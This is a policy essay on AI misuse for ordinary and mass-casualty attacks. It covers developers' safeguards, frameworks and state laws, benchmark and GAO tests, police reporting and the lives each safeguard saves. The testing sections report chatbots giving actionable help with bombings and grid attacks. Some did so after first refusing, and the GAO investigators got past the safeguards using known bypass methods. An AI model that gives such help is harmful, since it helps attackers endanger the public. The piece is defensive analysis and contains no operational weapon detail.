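| Protection of targets | Large, but only at the protected place | Little against an epidemic | Queues, inconvenience and public money |

These ratings are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, since no study has compared all five.

### How the safeguards work and who pays for them

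A refusal withholds information, so it can stop only an attacker who needs that information. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, an outsider needed 5 hours to plan a crude attack and 400 hours to plan a sophisticated one. A refusal therefore adds at most 5 hours to the crude attacker's planning. Bombings fall between the two in how much information they require.

Refusals also block more legitimate users when many innocent people ask the same questions as attackers. Cooks ask about knives, hunters about rifles, and novelists about murder. The US Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, points out that generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones. A model that refused every question a knife attacker might ask would turn away many cooks and barely hinder the attacker. Far fewer people need detailed help with a dangerous virus,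 although some of those who do are developing vaccines.

Developers supplement the model's own refusals with other safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes a plan from October 2024 with four layers of protection. In the first, separate AI models called classifiers check each request and score the answer as the main model writes it, so they can stop a dangerous answer before it is finished. In the second, slower checks examine conversations in more depth, possibly with a less capable model scanning everything and passing anything suspicious to a more capable one. The third layer detects new ways around the safeguards and quickly fixes the weaknesses they exploit. The fourth, access control, adjusts the safeguards for different groups of users.

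Access control lets a developer keep strict safeguards for the public without blocking legitimate research. Under Anthropic's plan, staff judge whether an applicant is trustworthy and whether the proposed use is beneficial. In November 2026, the company released the same underlying model as two products, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An independent scientist or a small laboratory in a poor country may find it harder to qualify than a large university would.

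Vetting is a weak defence against insiders. Bruce Ivins, the army's anthrax researcher, would presumably have passed any such check. Biomedical organisations also employ people who have access to a laboratory but lack expertise in making weapons, and good advice could matter most to them. Developers therefore have good reason to keep monitoring users after vetting them.

Controls on materials work equally well whether an attacker got advice from a chatbot, a textbook or anywhere else. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for example, can check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms and check who is buying. This screening adds some time and paperwork for honest laboratories, and it does little to stop someone whose employer already has the organism. For crude attacks, governments can restrict guns and the ingredients of explosives, but they can't realistically restrict kitchen knives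 or vans.

Barriers and metal detectors also work regardless of what the attacker has read. They are well suited to crude attacks because these usually require the attacker to reach a particular crowd or building. An epidemic has no single target to protect, so the closest equivalents are vaccines, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks.

### What developers' frameworks and state laws cover

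Developers' most demanding misuse commitments mainly concern sophisticated attacks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and then use it. It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of scarce world-class specialists to develop something at least as harmful as COVID-19.

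Once a model reaches the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic promises strong classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, and continual testing for ways around its safeguards. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use. It also thinks every developer should have to make a strong argument that its models won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

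OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, while nuclear and radiological weapons are only a research area. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of danger. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could create new ones. OpenAI may soon change these categories or levels. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after a model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

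Thresholds like these can be vague about how many people a model has to help. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices to create a biological or chemical threat, or all of them. Among the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model, 0.01 percent would be 2,000 people, who could include someone who wants to start an epidemic.

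State laws set a much lower bar for the number of victims but still limit the kinds of attack that count. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
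- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The state legislature originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, then amended the Act to follow California's definition closely.

These definitions leave out some very deadly crude attacks. The truck attack in Nice killed 86 people, well over California's threshold. If a chatbot had helped the driver plan it, it still wouldn't have met the definition, because a truck isn't a CBRN weapon and a human was in charge throughout.

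Anthropic uses "catastrophic" more narrowly still, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so it covers the legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) has also published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

Nathan Heath, who tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant, thinks these arrangements neglect terrorism. In *Closing the Gap* (2026), he finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't treat terrorism as a distinct risk in their frameworks, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of CBRN weapons. The EU's code doesn't list terrorism separately either. A proposed US law would require intelligence officials to assess terrorists' use of AI every year for six years, but wouldn't require developers to test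 or change anything.

Despite the omission, developers don't ignore ordinary violence. Heath notes that all three prohibit terrorist uses of their products, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported testing recent models on extremism. But developers have publicly promised safeguards for models that tests show have reached a biological threshold, and there is no such threshold for giving good advice on shootings.

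### Testing models on ordinary attacks

Tech Against Terrorism built its 27-model benchmark partly to fill this gap. The benchmark is the source of the earlier finding that about a third of the responses gave an attacker real help. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026) also reports that models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. In another 15 percent of cases, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

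Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about blades, getting hold of guns, or improvised chemical weapons. The low rate for blades is partly defensible, since there is little useful information to withhold and many innocent people ask about knives. That defense doesn't apply to improvised chemical weapons. The high refusal rate for explosives also shows that developers can train models to refuse requests about a conventional weapon, even one without its own threshold in the two frameworks described above.

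Safeguards inside a model help only until someone removes them. Two openly released models complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests once their safeguards were gone. Nobody can recall an openly released model after people have downloaded it, and its users can run it where no company can monitor them, so only safeguards outside the AI system still apply to them.

The benchmark's testers judged whether each response went beyond what a web search would easily find, but they didn't compare people with and without AI, so "uplift" here means something weaker than it does in a trial. The result could also understate the problem, because testers covered only 26 of the 151 uses on the organisation's list and asked single questions in English, whereas a real attacker could keep asking.

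A later round covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a model fails if it gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100. A model that gave such an answer to 3 in every 1,000 requests, at random, would have about a 59 percent chance of failing a 300-request test (1 − 0.997³⁰⁰). This very strict standard makes sense for weapons that could kill thousands, because one good answer might be enough. It is much less informative about ordinary attacks, where what matters is how often many users get help.

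How a test defines help matters as much as its pass mark. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests from late 2025 in which researchers posed as users planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence in only 12 percent of cases. The 75 percent figure is more than twice the share of helpful answers in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, perhaps partly because the researchers counted things like campus maps, which anyone could find without AI. The low rate of discouragement is more troubling, because a chatbot could discourage a user who mentions violence without deciding whether a map is dangerous.

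In November 2026 the US government published the results of its own test. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) randomly assigned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each to plan a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Using well-known ways around the safeguards, they got feasible plans from all four within 12 hours. They checked the information through their own research and with the commander of a city bomb squad. The companies told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests in the spring.

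Both scenarios used conventional weapons, so the test suggests that safeguards against ordinary attacks were weak at the time. It can't show precisely how weak, because the investigators tested each chatbot only once. Four successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47 percent, even if the tests were otherwise alike. The GAO also had no comparison group working without AI, and nobody tried to carry out the plans.

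The test has had political effects anyway. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is preparing hearings.

### Tumbler Ridge and reports to the police

Someone who is refused an answer can still try something else, but a report to the police might stop the attack altogether. According to the Czech news report *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (Novinky.cz), OpenAI blocked an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar but did not alert the police at the time. Eight months later, Van Rootselaar carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died.

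Schuurman and colleagues found that lone actors often reveal their intentions long before attacking. Some presumably now reveal them to a chatbot. When a company blocks such an account without telling anyone, it may lose its only way to see what the person does next, since they can switch to another chatbot or stop using one.

Perhaps OpenAI should have called the police, but this case alone can't establish that a report would have prevented the shooting. The police might have had no grounds to act, or might have visited and found nothing. Any general rule about reporting also depends heavily on how many other people had their accounts blocked for similar reasons and never hurt anyone, which can't be learned from this case.

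Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that 100,000 accounts a year contain worrying talk of violence, and that ten of their owners are really planning an attack. A company could choose between two rules for reporting them:

| Rule | Planners reported | Other people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: reports 90% of planners and 1% of the others | 9 | About 1,000 |
| Narrow: reports 50% of planners and 0.1% of the others | 5 | About 100 |

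The narrow rule spares about 900 people a police inquiry but misses four more planned attacks. About 95 percent of its reports still concern people who weren't planning an attack. Some will be writing fiction. Others will be frightened by their own thoughts, and if they expect a chatbot to report them, they may stop talking about those thoughts to anyone.

The best rule depends on what happens after a report. If officers arrive with guns drawn, 900 false reports do serious harm. The broad rule looks much better if a trained team phones and offers help instead. A company could also reduce errors by having people review the worst cases and by looking beyond violent language for signs of preparation, such as a date or a chosen target.

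One company's records may show only part of a plot. Heath proposes a shared system in which AI developers, online platforms and governments would collect and check signs of terrorist misuse, then pass warnings to those who need them. The Washington Examiner reports that Rebecca Hersman has proposed a similar centre because intelligence agencies, technology companies and independent researchers each hold part of the information. Such a system could detect someone who moves from one chatbot to another, but it would also spread false suspicions more widely, so it would need strict rules about who can see a flagged person's name and for how long.

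### Comparing lives saved

The value of a safeguard depends on what blocked attackers do next. As a formula:

harm averted = attempts stopped × (harm of the blocked method − share displaced × harm of the substitute)

Suppose a safeguard stops two ordinary attacks a year that would each have killed five people. If 80 percent of the blocked attackers switch to an equally deadly method, the safeguard saves 2 × (5 − 0.8 × 5) = 2 lives a year.

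Now suppose that a different safeguard stops 10 percent of attacks that would each kill 100,000 people. Displacement hardly matters here, because a substitute that kills five people is trivial by comparison. What matters is how often someone would otherwise carry out such an attack:

| Without the safeguard, one such attack every | Lives saved a year, on average |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 100 |
| 1,000 years | 10 |
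| 5,000 years | 2 |
| 10,000 years | 1 |

The two safeguards are equally valuable if the large attack would happen once in 5,000 years. Righetti's estimates imply a much higher rate once AI is good enough. But they depend on a guess about how many people would try, and attack records are too short to show what the true rate would be.

The formula also shows why refusals and police reports can have very different effects on ordinary attackers. After a refusal, the two attackers in the example are likely to switch methods because nobody has stopped them personally. If a report leads to an arrest or to effective help, the share who switch could fall close to zero, and intervening in the same two cases would save about ten lives instead of two.

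Blocking one crude method can even increase deaths. In START's data, attackers carried out 26 percent of bomb plots and 42 percent of gun plots. If either kind of attack kills five people when it goes ahead, a bomb plot causes 1.3 expected deaths and a gun plot 2.1. If a refusal makes 80 percent of would-be bombers switch to guns, each blocked bomb plot adds about 0.4 expected deaths (0.8 × 2.1 − 1.3). The refusal saves lives only if fewer than about 62 percent switch.

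This means that a developer can't measure lives saved by counting refusals. Developers should still refuse to help people build bombs, because some bombs kill far more than five people, many would-be bombers can't get a gun, and better advice might raise the 26 percent.

### Should developers shift their effort to ordinary attacks?

The best argument for shifting safeguards towards ordinary attacks is that these attacks are happening now, and some of the attackers have used AI. Hadley wants developers to treat terrorist misuse as a safety category of its own and to test for it before release. Tech Against Terrorism also says governments' reviews of new models mainly target cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Juelich, drawing on the Boko Haram interviews, wants companies and governments to concentrate on what the Washington Examiner calls the "operational middle ground", where AI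 helps groups with routine problems. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warned more broadly in 2025 that specialised thresholds could draw attention away from the hazards of existing models.

Hadley and Heath's proposals would create more work of the kind they do. Tech Against Terrorism offers to work with developers on testing, and Heath runs a company that turns such tests into advice on governance. This professional interest is no reason to reject the evidence, and the GAO, which has no such interest, reached a similar conclusion about the weakness of the safeguards.

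Working on ordinary attacks also lets developers learn from experience. They can study real cases, change their safeguards, and see within a few years whether dangerous users get less help. They can't learn about epidemics this way without a disaster.

Opportunity cost is another argument for aiming AI safeguards at ordinary attacks, since money and attention spent on hypothetical attacks can't be used to prevent the next shooting. But the same argument can equally favour spending less on AI safeguards. If AI adds little to a knife attack, then a year spent improving a chatbot's answers about knives is also a poor use of time, and the money might save more lives if it went to the police, mental health services or barriers around crowded streets.

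One argument for keeping safeguards focused on mass-casualty weapons is the scale of the possible harm, shown in the table above. Another is that refusals hinder sophisticated attacks more than crude ones, and refusing help with sophisticated attacks inconveniences fewer legitimate users.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* offers a reason to worry less about biological and cyber misuse, which is that small-scale misuse would probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse, and a company can withdraw a model it hosts on its own computers. This is reasonable for cyberattacks and poisons, where attackers can start small. It is much less reassuring for a contagious disease, because the first successful attempt could also be large-scale, and withdrawing the model afterwards wouldn't stop the disease.

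However, the next hour of work should go where it would save the most lives, which isn't necessarily where the total risk is largest. Suppose developers have already made the easy improvements to biological safeguards, and another year of work would raise the share of attacks stopped from 10 to 11 percent. If someone would otherwise carry out a 100,000-death attack once a century, that year of work saves ten lives a year on average. If the rate is once in 10,000 years, it saves one life a decade. A developer that has barely tested its models on ordinary attacks might save two lives a year with a few weeks of work.

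Some extra work on ordinary attacks is therefore worthwhile even for someone who thinks epidemics are the greater danger. It should focus mainly on bomb-making, where information matters more than in knife attacks, and on deciding when to report a user. Extending strict refusals to everything a violent person might ask would deny the public a great deal of legitimate help while barely hindering attackers. Vetting and strict classifiers make more sense for chemical and biological weapons, along with checks on DNA orders and materials to catch people using AI models whose safeguards have been removed.
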